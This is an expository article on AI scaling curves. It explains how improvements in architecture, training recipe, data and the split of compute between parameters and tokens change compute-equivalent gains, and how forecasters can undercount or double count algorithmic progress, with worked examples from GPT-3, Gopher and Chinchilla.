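# Architectural and Algorithmic Improvements as a Source of AI Progress Beyond the Scaling Curve

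## What a scaling curve measures and what it holds fixed

A scaling curve shows how an AI model's performance changes with the amount of computation used to train it. Researchers draw one by training a series of models in the same way at different sizes, and for language models the results have fallen on smooth lines. The companies behind ChatGPT and its rivals use these curves to plan their training runs, and forecasters extend them to estimate what a run ten or a hundred times larger would achieve. Because each curve holds the training method fixed, it leaves out new network designs, better training procedures and better data, all of which reduce the computation needed for a given result. The size of the resulting forecast error depends on how fast methods improve and on whether the improvements still work in very large runs.

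### Compute, loss and the power law

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of one. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, a large set of adjustable numbers. Training runs the model on a large amount of text and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the tokens that actually come next. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

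Training a typical language model takes roughly six operations per parameter for each training token. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) derive the six in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* by counting. Running the model forward on one token takes two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and the backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, takes about four. OpenAI's GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020). Its training therefore took about 3.15 × 10²³ operations, or some 3,600 petaflop-days, the unit both papers use.

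The vertical axis usually shows the loss, which is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave each token in a test text before seeing it. A lower loss means better predictions. A loss of 2.0 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of 13.5%, and a loss of 1.9 means 15%.

Kaplan and colleagues trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. For each amount of compute they looked for the model size that reached the lowest loss. After a correction for batch size (the amount of text that the model processes between one update of its parameters and the next), the best results lay close to

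$$L(C) = \left(\frac{C_0}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

where $C$ is training compute and $C_0$ is about 3.1 × 10⁸ petaflop-days. This is a power law, and on logarithmic axes it is a straight line. The exponent is small. Doubling the compute lowers the loss by 3.4%, a tenfold increase lowers it by 11%, and halving the loss would take about a million times more compute. What impressed people was the regularity, since the same line fitted across eight orders of magnitude.

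Brown and colleagues trained eight models, from 125 million parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion, and found that the power law continued for two further orders of magnitude with only small deviations. In the 2020 online essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, which reprints both plots, the writer Gwern admits to having expected returns to flatten by about 100 billion parameters. GPT-3 was well past that size, and Gwern observed that "the scaling curves still are not bending". Gwern concluded that models with trillions of parameters would be worth building. Much of the later argument about forecasting AI from compute starts from these two plots.

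### The irreducible part

The formula above cannot hold indefinitely, because its predicted loss goes to zero and no model can predict text perfectly when a sentence often has several reasonable continuations. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged this, although they saw no levelling off in their data. They also noticed that their own fits eventually contradict each other. At around 10⁴ petaflop-days, give or take a factor of ten, the loss predicted from compute drops below what the slowly growing training set should allow. A few months later, GPT-3's training compute came within a factor of three of that central value.

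The usual repair is to add a constant. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, fitted curves of the form

$$L(C) = L_\infty + \left(\frac{C_0}{C}\right)^{\alpha}$$

to models of images, video and mathematics problems. The constant $L_\infty$ is the irreducible loss, an estimate of the randomness that would remain for a perfect predictor, and the second term is the reducible loss, which more compute can remove. For language they could not yet estimate the constant, even with GPT-3's results. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models and split the reducible part in two:

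$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $E$ is the irreducible loss, the second term is the penalty for having only $N$ parameters, and the third is the penalty for training on only $D$ tokens.

*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) fitted this formula to runs on C4, a collection of web text, and its coefficients put the floor at about 1.87. For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, each penalty is then about 0.08 and the loss is 2.02. Doubling both parameters and tokens takes four times the compute and removes 22% of the reducible part of the loss, but lowers the total only to 1.99. A curve of total loss can therefore look nearly flat while the reducible part is still falling at its old rate. For the same reason, exponents from different papers are comparable only if both subtracted a floor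 or neither did.

All of these formulas are fits to data. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that they had no solid theory to explain theirs. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the more elaborate formula also becomes less accurate as the gap in compute grows between the runs used to fit it and the run being predicted. This error arises even when the training method stays the same.

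### What stays the same along the curve

The training runs on a scaling curve share a recipe, meaning everything that defines a run except its size. The recipe consists mainly of the architecture, the optimiser, the data and the rule for dividing compute between parameters and tokens.

Kaplan and colleagues' curve describes networks with one architecture, or layout, called the transformer. A transformer processes all the tokens of a passage in parallel, and in each layer a step called attention lets every position draw on the most relevant earlier positions. The older LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads one token at a time and carries forward a memory of fixed size. Kaplan and colleagues also trained LSTMs on the same text. The LSTMs did as well as transformers on tokens near the start of a passage but worse on later ones.

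The paper's well-known finding that architectural details hardly matter applies only to the proportions of a transformer. Varying the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40, with the parameter count held constant, changed the loss by a few per cent at most. The finding does not extend to replacing the transformer with another kind of network, as the LSTM results showed.

Another variation, the mixture of experts, replaces some layers of the network with many parallel sub-networks, and a small router sends each token through only a few of them. The model can then store far more parameters than it uses on any one token, so the sixfold rule for compute applies only to the parameters in use. Kaplan and colleagues' transformers were all dense, meaning that they used every parameter on every token.

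An optimiser is the rule that turns the model's errors into changes to its parameters. Kaplan and colleagues used Adam, which sets the step size separately for each parameter, for most runs. For the largest, they used a related optimiser, Adafactor, because of memory limits. The overall step size followed a set schedule, rising during a short warm-up and then slowly declining to zero.

The data were WebText2, a collection of web pages linked on Reddit, where each link had earned at least three points from other users. The constant $C_0$ depends on this choice of data and on how the text is split into tokens, so comparing two models' losses is not very informative unless both are measured on the same test text. The data may also affect the shape of the curve. Muennighoff and colleagues point out that, for the compute budget of DeepMind's Gopher model, Hoffmann and colleagues' results imply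 a best model size of 40 billion parameters on one body of web text and 73 billion on C4. The two figures come from different fitting methods, so the data may not account for the whole gap.

Finally, a scaling curve holds fixed the rule for dividing compute between model size and training tokens. Kaplan and colleagues recommended using ten times as much compute to train a model about 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues later corrected this, recommending that both grow in equal proportion. A curve drawn under one rule does not show what the same compute would achieve under the other.

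The models on a real scaling curve share a single recipe only approximately. GPT-3 used a sparser form of attention in alternate layers and drew 60% of its training mix from a filtered web crawl, and all eight sizes were trained on 300 billion tokens regardless of the compute-optimal number for each. GPT-3's agreement with the earlier line is therefore a slightly weaker test of that line than the plot suggests.

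### Compute-equivalent gain and effective compute

When a laboratory changes the recipe, it moves to a new curve. Researchers can measure the improvement as the drop in loss at equal compute, but they more often measure how much less compute the new recipe needs to reach the same loss. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) formalize this second measure in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. In their definition, the new recipe has a compute-equivalent gain of $f(C)$ if, with compute $C/f(C)$, it matches what the old recipe achieves with $C$.

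If the efficiency gain is 2 and the old recipe needs 10²² operations to reach some loss, the new one needs 5 × 10²¹. Training with the new recipe for the full 10²² operations reaches the loss that the old one would have needed 2 × 10²² to reach. That larger figure is the run's effective compute, which Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, defines as the efficiency gain multiplied by the training compute.

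Because the curves are so flat, modest differences in loss correspond to large multiples of compute. On Kaplan and colleagues' line, a recipe that lowers the loss by 3.4% has a compute-equivalent gain of 2, and one that lowers it by 10% has a gain of about 8. An error of 1% in the loss likewise becomes an error of about 22% in the gain.

Researchers can estimate a gain without two complete curves. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, look for a smaller model with an enhancement that outperforms a larger one without it. The ratio of the larger model's training compute to the smaller one's is then a lower bound on the gain from the enhancement. If a result is old enough, researchers can instead track how much compute is needed to match it over time. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency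 of Neural Networks*, found that by 2019 it took 44 times less compute to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. Inefficient training of the original model makes later progress look larger, and they add that the factor would have been 30 if AlexNet's developers had stopped training after 62 passes through the data.

This definition causes trouble in practice because the gain may change with scale. If the gain is constant, the old and new curves are parallel when compute is on a logarithmic axis, and one number describes the improvement at every scale. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) separates such advances from compute-dependent ones, which help little or even do harm at small scale but bring larger gains with more compute. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, the advantage of transformers over LSTMs was 7.9-fold at one level of loss and 29-fold at a lower one.

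The gain also depends on the older recipe used as the reference, so a figure for effective compute means little unless the reader knows which recipe that is. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers. By their extrapolation, the series' compute-equivalent gain over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, while its gain over dense transformers stays at 2.

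### Scaling curves and time trends

Forecasters also use plots with dates on the horizontal axis. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into a single score for each model. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reports a time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would take. Plotting either measure against release date gives a time trend. Epoch AI notes that either could also go on the vertical axis of a scaling curve. This may be one reason people confuse the two plots.

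The models on a time trend differ in architecture, data, training methods and budget, because each was built with what its developers had at the time. They may also differ in further training after the main run, or in extra computation while answering. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) place models of different dates on one capability scale, without assuming anything about how capability depends on time or compute, and use that scale to measure progress over time. They estimate algorithmic efficiency separately.

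The distinction affects the numbers. Suppose training compute grows fourfold a year, close to the historical rate that Gundlach and colleagues cite for notable models. Suppose also that better recipes multiply effective compute by another factor of three each year (published estimates vary widely), and that a capability score rises 10 points for every tenfold increase in effective compute.

| Starting point | What the forecaster counts | Implied growth per year | Points per year |
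|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling curve | Growth in compute only | 4× | 6.0 |
| Scaling curve | Growth in compute and better recipes | 12× | 10.8 |
| Time trend | The trend as it stands | 12× | 10.8 |
| Time trend | The trend plus better recipes | 36× | 15.6 |

The two middle rows agree, as they should. The first row omits recipe improvements, and the last counts them twice, as though recipes improved ninefold a year. Over five years, this double counting inflates effective compute by a factor of 243.

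It can still make sense to adjust a time trend, but only for a departure from the past rate, because the trend already includes that rate. In this example, if compute growth slowed to a factor of two a year while recipes kept improving at the same pace, the trend should fall to 7.8 points.

A third kind of plot falls between these two. It shows released models from different years against their training compute, and it looks like a scaling curve. Because the later models tend to have both more compute and better recipes, a line through them will usually be steeper than the curve for any one recipe. A forecaster who then adds a separate allowance for algorithmic progress again counts part of that progress twice.

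## The argument that extending the curve forecasts too little

A forecaster who extends a scaling curve and counts only growth in compute is assuming that developers will keep using the recipe behind the curve. The argument against doing this has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A scaling curve describes models that share one recipe.
2. Developers keep improving their recipes, so later runs need less compute for the same result.
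3. The first run at a new scale is especially inefficient, because its developers have no experience at that scale and cannot afford to repeat the run.
4. Later models will therefore perform better than the curve predicts for the compute they use.

The conclusion also depends on an unlisted assumption: improvements that researchers find in small or old models must still help in larger ones.

Developers' inexperience supports the conclusion less than it seems to. Suppose every first run needs five times as much compute as a well-prepared repeat would. GPT-3 and a successor with a hundred times its compute are then equally inefficient, so the line through them has the usual slope, and extending it predicts the successor correctly. Wasteful first runs cause an underestimate if the forecaster wants to know what a second team could achieve at GPT-3's scale, or if the waste shrinks as developers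 gain experience. Steady improvement in recipes has a wider effect because it also helps each year's largest run.

Developers can also prepare for a first run. Gwern notes in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that extensive research on smaller models allowed OpenAI to train GPT-3 in a single run. GPT-3 then landed close to the line extrapolated from those smaller models. This is good evidence that the large run went as planned, but little evidence of how efficient the plan was, because the small models used much the same recipe.

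### Gwern's case from GPT-3

Gwern made an early version of this argument in a 2020 essay, calling GPT-3 "a magnificently obsolete architecture from early 2018", which OpenAI had kept mostly because its engineers had already debugged the software around it. GPT-3 was trained by next-token prediction, the simplest method available, on a set of web text small enough to fit on a laptop. Gwern pointed out that leaving out PDFs excluded large collections of books and scientific papers. GPT-3 could read only a short passage at a time. OpenAI had not searched automatically for a better architecture, nor had it automatically adjusted the training settings during the run, which Gwern thought might speed up training more than threefold.

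Some of the faults on Gwern's list lie outside training. Poor prompts and crude methods of choosing each output token lowered GPT-3's benchmark scores, and fixing them would raise those scores without retraining the model. Such fixes are a reason to expect more from a given amount of training compute, but they would not change the loss on a scaling curve.

Gwern expected costs to fall with practice, and cited an OpenAI game-playing system whose second version needed only 20% of the training. A footnote to the essay extends GPT-3's curve to a rough estimate of human performance at predicting text. Reaching that level would take 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute, which would have cost about $10 trillion in 2020. If the cost of a given performance halves every 16 months, a rate Gwern took from Hernandez and Brown, it would fall to about $1 billion by 2038. Gwern called the extrapolation irresponsible,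 and the estimate of human performance is shaky, but the ten-thousandfold drop in cost comes entirely from the assumed halving rate, not the scaling curve.

Two years later, in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern still thought that people used these models "in extremely dumb ways". By then Hoffmann and colleagues had shown that the largest models had trained on too few tokens for their size, a large inefficiency that the 2020 list had missed. Gwern had also given up on one of the listed remedies, automated architecture search, which now looked like a waste of compute compared with enlarging a standard model. So a visible flaw in a recipe is weak evidence that fixing it will yield a large gain.

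### What three years of growth add up to

*Trends in AI*, by Epoch AI, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six. An efficiency gain of three times a year is close to the 2.83 that Gundlach and colleagues quote from an earlier study of language models from 2012 to 2023.

Compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, so over three years they grow by factors of 125 and 27, and effective compute grows by the product, about 3,400. If the reducible loss falls as $C^{-0.08}$, where $C$ is effective compute, the extra compute alone removes 32% of it, and the efficiency gains raise the reduction to 48%. A forecaster who counts only compute would expect a 48% reduction after five years instead of three.

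The answer depends heavily on the efficiency rate, and nobody knows that rate well. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) gives a best guess of about tenfold a year when training after the main run is included, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times. The table shows how the answer changes with the assumptions. Its last column gives the time a compute-only forecast would allow for three years of progress.

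| Compute growth per year | Efficiency growth per year | Compute after three years | Effective compute after three years | Compute-only forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5× | 2× | 125× | 1,000× | 4.3 years |
| 5× | 3× | 125× | 3,375× | 5.0 years |
| 5× | 10× | 125× | 125,000× | 7.3 years |
| 2.5× | 3× | 16× | 422× | 6.6 years |

The last row assumes that compute grows more slowly, at the current rate Epoch AI reports for growth in the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter. Ignoring efficiency is a more serious omission when compute grows more slowly, provided that efficiency keeps improving at the same pace. Whether efficiency would do so depends on how the gain from a better recipe varies with scale.

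### How a gain can grow with compute

Suppose the old recipe has a reducible loss of $aC^{-\alpha}$ and the new one has $bC^{-\beta}$. The irreducible part depends on the text, so it is the same for both and drops out. The definition of compute-equivalent gain then requires

$$b\left(\frac{C}{f(C)}\right)^{-\beta} = aC^{-\alpha}$$

Solving for the gain gives

$$f(C) = \left(\frac{a}{b}\right)^{1/\beta} C^{\,1-\alpha/\beta}$$

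If the exponents are equal, $C$ cancels and the new curve is the old one shifted sideways. If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the new curve is steeper and the gain grows with compute.

If $\alpha = 0.08$ and $\beta = 0.10$, the gain grows as $C^{0.2}$, so a gain of 10 at 10¹⁸ FLOP becomes 100 at 10²³. The gain is 1 at 10¹³ FLOP, and below that the new recipe is worse than the old one. A researcher with a small compute budget could therefore reasonably reject an improvement that would save a large laboratory 99% of its compute.

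In this formula $C$ is the compute of the old recipe. A forecaster usually knows the budget of the new run and wants its effective compute, which calls for a slightly different function:

$$g(C) = \left(\frac{a}{b}\right)^{1/\alpha} C^{\,\beta/\alpha-1}$$

In the example, a new-recipe run of 10²³ FLOP has a gain of about 316, not 100. The gain is 100 for a new-recipe run of 10²¹ FLOP, which matches an old-recipe run of 10²³ FLOP. The two functions agree when the gain is constant, but when it changes with scale, a quoted multiplier is ambiguous unless it is clear which run's compute it refers to.

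Gundlach and colleagues fitted such curves to small models trained on web text and found exponents of 0.067 for an LSTM and 0.093 for a modern transformer. With these rounded values, the formula gives gains of about 7 and 25 at the two loss levels where they report 7.9 and 29, and rounding can account for the difference. Small differences in the exponents matter more in extrapolation. They estimate total progress of 3,360× by 2023, but the total ranged from 485× to 35,860× when they changed the gap between the exponents by a quarter in either direction while keeping the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed.

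A gain can also vary with compute in a way that a simple change of exponent doesn't describe. Gundlach and colleagues calculate what developers gained by switching from Kaplan and colleagues' rule for dividing compute to Hoffmann and colleagues' rule, assuming that Hoffmann and colleagues' loss formula is correct. Their expression gives a gain of about 2.6 at 10¹⁶ FLOP, almost exactly 1 at 10¹⁹, 3.4 at 10²² and 7 at 10²³. The two rules nearly agree around 10¹⁹ FLOP, so a comparison there would have shown almost no benefit from switching.

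### Progress relative to which recipe

The same mathematics explains why Gundlach and colleagues found that a single series of mixture-of-experts transformers gains 63% a year when measured against LSTMs but 0% against dense transformers. The models in the series differ only in training compute, which grows 4.1-fold a year. Because the transformer's curve is steeper than the LSTM's, the gain over LSTMs rises with compute. With the rounded exponents, $g(C)$ gives 59% a year for a transformer with 2017-style components and 73% for a modern one, and the published 63% lies between them.

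The 63% in this series comes entirely from using more compute with an existing recipe. Gundlach and colleagues warn that progress measured against an old reference can continue indefinitely without improving current models.

Whether extending the curve forecasts too little depends on which curve the forecaster extends. Extending an LSTM's curve would badly underestimate transformers, which have a steeper slope. A dense transformer's curve already includes that slope, so adding 63% a year for algorithmic progress would count it twice and inflate the estimate of effective compute by a factor of 4.3 over three years.

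This weakens the calculation of 3,400×. If the transformer's slope accounted for 63% a year within the historical threefold annual gain, a forecaster who starts from a transformer's curve should count only the remaining factor of 1.84 a year. Effective compute would then grow by about 780× in three years. The two rates come from different studies, so dividing one by the other gives only a rough estimate, but a forecaster should still use a rate that applies to the same recipe as the curve.

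The 0% figure depends on an assumption that may not hold. Gundlach and colleagues took the twofold gain from mixture of experts from other papers and treated it as constant. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies that found the gain growing with compute, one reporting a sevenfold gain at 10²² FLOP and the other a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰. If either is right, the series also makes progress against dense transformers, though Gundlach and colleagues' general point about the choice of reference would still hold.

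### Gains that need more compute

A critic can object that the forecaster has counted the same growth twice, once as compute and again as the efficiency that the compute made possible. Compute and efficiency have risen together for more than a decade, so it is hard to separate their effects using released models alone. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that compute, more than the passage of time, may explain most of the measured algorithmic progress. They estimate gains of 3,360× between 2012 and 2023 for developers who kept up with the growth in training budgets. For developers who stayed at 10¹⁶ FLOP, progress could have been as little as 20×, or growth of roughly a third a year.

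The objection is strongest if compute growth slows. If an improvement's gain over LSTMs rises 63% a year while compute grows 4.1-fold a year, that gain would rise about 37% a year with 2.5-fold compute growth, and not at all with constant compute. The last row of the table would then be too optimistic, because it keeps efficiency growth at threefold a year.

Finding improvements may require compute as well. Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the algorithmic improvements that help most at scale also take the most compute to discover and validate. Forethought argues that finding scale-dependent improvements takes less research skill at large scale. Such an improvement may barely beat a well-tuned older method at small scale, but even a clumsy version wins easily at large scale, so researchers are more likely to notice it.

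While compute is growing, extending an old curve still forecasts too little, because the curve omits improvements that will arrive anyway. The mistake is to assume that efficiency would keep improving at the same rate if compute were capped. That error may be smaller than Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest. Epoch AI observed in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and better data seemed a likelier explanation than scale-dependent algorithms.

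### Running out of data

The curve may instead flatten, in which case extending it would forecast too much progress. One of the reasons for doubt that Gwern listed in 2020 was that learning the subtler aspects of reasoning from text might take more text than exists. In the earlier example of a model with 70 billion parameters, the parameter penalty and the data penalty each added about 0.08 to a floor of 1.87. If developers had no further text, extra parameters could remove only the parameter penalty, and the loss would level off at about 1.95 however much compute they used.

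A forecast from the old curve would then be too high because it ignores the data shortage and too low because it ignores better recipes, so the overall error could go in either direction. The two effects are also connected. Beren claims in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is really better data. A forum post introducing the piece predicts that data will run out between 2028 and 2031 and that progress will be slower than people expect. If Beren is right about the past, a data shortage could slow improvements in recipes as well as the growth of training runs.

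Data can improve without new human text. Developers filter what they have, change the mixture, and train on text that other models generate. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small model that learned from the outputs of BERT, an earlier transformer. DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with only 3% of the compute used to train BERT. This method requires someone to train the larger model first, so it helps the teams that follow much more than the team at the frontier. The example also does not show that a model can outperform the one it learned from.

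### Lower loss and useful ability

Even if we could forecast loss perfectly, we might not be able to predict much about what a model can do. In *larger language models may disappoint you*, nost (2021) accepted that more compute would keep lowering the loss, and that a model able to predict text perfectly would have a large fraction of human abilities. nost disagreed with Gwern and other enthusiasts about how much useful ability each affordable increase in compute would add. If most of the important abilities appeared only when loss was very close to its irreducible level, the curve could continue for many orders of magnitude without much practical result.

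The evidence for this came from GPT-3's test results. Given a prompt with some worked examples, GPT-3 did about as well on most tasks as BERT-Large, a model one five-hundredth its size that had been trained further on each task. The comparison favours BERT-Large, since training on a task makes clear what the tester wants. nost recognised this and concluded that either prompting had hidden much of GPT-3's ability or the extra size had added little. By the time the draft came out, nost no longer fully endorsed all of it and had added a note about a method of tuning prompts that made GPT models competitive with BERT models of similar size.

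The objection applies equally to forecasts with and without recipe improvements. Multiplying effective compute by 27 predicts a lower loss, but the forecaster still needs separate evidence that the lower loss is useful. The loose connection between loss and ability can also make a forecast based on the curve too low. Since September 2024 developers have released reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its capabilities index has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. A curve of pretraining loss, the loss from the main training run on text, does not capture that improvement.

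Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which trains models to reason, is probably the largest single source of recent improvement, according to Forethought. No published function yet relates the compute used for this training to an equivalent gain. How much models have improved in practical use is also uncertain, because developers can tune them to benchmarks. Epoch AI considers this a reason to be only slightly more sceptical of fast progress, since some of the gains carry over to other tasks.

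## First training runs compared with later repeats

Laboratories seldom train the same very large model twice. Hoffmann and colleagues note that such a run is usually feasible only once, so developers must choose the model's size and settings beforehand. Most evidence on wasteful first runs therefore comes from near repeats. DeepMind trained two differently proportioned models with the same large compute budget, other researchers retrained a smaller version of GPT-3 with better settings, and many people have retrained GPT-2, which is now cheap. By this evidence, GPT-3 used two to five times the compute it needed by 2022 standards. The savings on GPT-2 are far larger, but they also reflect cheaper chips, better data and seven years of research.

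### One budget, two models

DeepMind trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues then used about the same compute to train Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. They treat the two amounts of compute as equal, although the rule of six operations per parameter per token puts Chinchilla's about 17% higher.

Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on almost every test. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, it scored 67.6%, against 60.0% for Gopher and 43.9% for GPT-3. On 62 tasks from the BIG-bench collection, it averaged 65.1% against Gopher's 54.4% and did worse on only four. It also predicted text better on every part of the Pile, a standard body of test text. But Chinchilla had four times as much training text as Gopher, and that text was more likely to include some of the test passages, so Hoffmann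 and colleagues put more weight on MMLU and BIG-bench.

Chinchilla and Gopher differ in more than the split between parameters and tokens. For Chinchilla, Hoffmann and colleagues switched to AdamW, a variant of the Adam optimiser, kept a more precise copy of the parameters during training and divided text into tokens slightly differently. In a test with 680 million parameters, the first two changes clearly lowered the loss by themselves. A cleaner comparison trained two models with 10²¹ operations each. For that amount of compute, Kaplan and colleagues' rule called for about 4.7 billion parameters, and Hoffmann and colleagues' rule for about 2.8 billion. The two models had the same batch size, learning rate and ratio of depth to width, and the smaller one ended with the lower loss. The split therefore matters, but it explains only part of Chinchilla's lead over Gopher.

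OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 1.7 tokens per parameter, too few for a model of its size. Later teams repeated the mistake, and some made it worse, because they were working from the same published advice and the example of GPT-3. AI21 Labs used about the same ratio for Jurassic-1, DeepMind used 1.1 for Gopher, and Microsoft and NVIDIA used only 0.5 for their 530-billion-parameter MT-NLG. A study of over 400 smaller models, rather than further experience with large ones, exposed the error.

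### Why the earlier rule was wrong

Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grows with compute $C$ as $C^{0.73}$. Hoffmann and colleagues found roughly $C^{0.5}$, which keeps the ratio of tokens to parameters constant.

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the discrepancy between their results and those of Kaplan and colleagues to the learning rate schedule, which sets the overall step size of the updates during training. Kaplan and colleagues used one long schedule for all their runs. A model measured early in that schedule had not yet benefited from the decline in the learning rate, so short runs looked worse than they should have.

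Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this explanation by reproducing Kaplan and colleagues' result and then correcting one feature at a time. They used over 900 training runs and models of 5 million to 901 million parameters. The table gives their results on RefinedWeb, a collection of web text. Each row keeps the corrections from the rows above it, except that the last row goes back to a learning rate that does not decline.

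| Correction | Exponent for model size | Best tokens per parameter, across budgets |
|---|---|---|
| None (Kaplan-style set-up) | 0.84 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Count the output layer's compute | 0.71 | 9 to 232 |
| Shorten the warm-up | 0.60 | 7 to 50 |
| Fit the learning-rate decline to each run | 0.57 | 10 to 39 |
| Tune the optimiser for each model size | 0.50 | 14 to 16 |

The output layer turns the network's internal state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving it out understated the compute by about 10% for the larger models in the study and about 90% for the smallest, because the layer is a small part of a large model but most of a tiny one.

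Kaplan and colleagues raised the learning rate over the first 1.57 billion tokens of training for every model. For the small models, this warm-up was at least as long as the best training run, so they needed extra tokens just to get past it. Small budgets therefore appeared to require many tokens per parameter. This artificial need disappeared as budgets grew, and the fitted rule assigned most of the extra compute to parameters.

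The optimiser settings caused a similar distortion. Every update used about half a million tokens, so the small models got only a few hundred updates. Porian and colleagues gave them smaller batches and adjusted the learning rate to match. Because small batches are noisier, they also had to change the AdamW setting that controls how much it smooths out noise between updates. With these changes the exponent was 0.50 even though the learning rate never declined, which is strong evidence against Hoffmann and colleagues' explanation.

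*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) traces the error mainly to how Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embeddings, the tables that convert tokens and their positions into lists of numbers. Pearce and Song took a loss formula fitted to Hoffmann and colleagues' data and applied it to models of the sizes Kaplan and colleagues had used, again leaving out the embeddings. The simulated exponent was 0.74 to 0.78, depending on the constants. Pearce and Song then trained five very small models and found an exponent of 0.49 with all parameters counted and 0.74 without the embeddings.

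By contrast, better counting closes only about 0.13 of the 0.34 gap in Porian and colleagues' experiments. The two analyses disagree partly because they start from different figures. Pearce and Song accept Kaplan and colleagues' published 0.73, which already includes a correction for batch size, whereas Porian and colleagues start from the uncorrected 0.88.

On either account, the fault was in the small experiments, so repeating GPT-3 at full size with the same number of tokens would not have revealed it. Porian and colleagues also found that shortening the warm-up and retuning the optimiser lowered the loss considerably in small runs but only slightly in larger ones. The bad settings did little harm at scale, but the rule that Kaplan and colleagues derived from them wasted a lot of compute. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, suggests that the correction took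 two years because it made little difference until training runs became huge, and because finding it required many expensive runs.

### What GPT-3 could have saved

The loss formula gives an estimate of how much compute GPT-3's training wasted. That training took $C = 3.15 \times 10^{23}$ operations. At 20 tokens per parameter, $C = 6N \times 20N = 120N^2$, so the same compute would train a model with about 51 billion parameters on about 1 trillion tokens. The formula gives a predicted loss for each of the two runs. The compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which the second run's compute could be reduced, keeping 20 tokens per parameter, before its predicted loss rose to GPT-3's.

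The answer depends on whose constants go into the formula. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of Hoffmann and colleagues' data points from a published graph and refitted the formula. They found the original fitting program had stopped before reaching the best fit, which one of the original study's lead authors confirmed. The published constants were also rounded, and rounding one exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 raised the data penalty by about 13% at 100 billion tokens.

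| Constants | Predicted loss, GPT-3's split | Predicted loss, 20 tokens per parameter | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | 2.002 | 1.961 | 2.6× |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 1.976 | 1.944 | 2.2× |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 2.009 | 1.992 | 1.6× |

The losses refer to DeepMind's text and tokens, so OpenAI would have measured different ones, and only the gains are informative. The lowest gain is probably the best estimate because it comes from the refitted formula, which recommends about 20 tokens per parameter. That agrees with Hoffmann and colleagues' two other methods and with how they trained Chinchilla, whereas their own constants recommend about 70. Still, the refit relies on points read off a graph, and some of its constants have large standard errors.

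Gopher had fewer tokens per parameter than GPT-3. If Gopher and Chinchilla used equal compute, the same arithmetic gives a gain of about 2.3 with the refitted constants and 4 with the published ones. OpenAI would have lost much more by following Kaplan and colleagues' rule exactly. At GPT-3's budget, the rule gives roughly 500 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, and correcting that split would give a gain of about 10 with the published constants. Because GPT-3 did not follow the rule exactly, the gain of 7 at 10²³ FLOP, which follows from Gundlach and colleagues' comparison of the two rules, does not apply to it.

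A developer can make this correction only once, because a model that already has the best split between parameters and training tokens has nothing more to gain from it. Gundlach and colleagues count it as one of the two largest sources of measured progress up to 2023, but a forecaster who extends a curve of models trained at 20 tokens per parameter should leave it out. It is still a reason to expect that training recipes contain other mistakes nobody has noticed, though it doesn't show how large the next one will be.

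### Retuning a smaller GPT-3

Before training, developers also have to choose settings called hyperparameters, such as the learning rate. The best values change with model size. In a simple image-recognition network, the best learning rate changed by about a factor of ten as the layers widened from 256 units to 8,192, and the small network's best rate worked very badly in the large one. A laboratory that cannot afford to search at full size has to guess from smaller models. Brown and colleagues describe GPT-3 as a "relatively straightforward scaling up" of GPT-2, but they lowered the learning rate as their models grew, from 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ at 125 million parameters to 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ at 6.7 billion.

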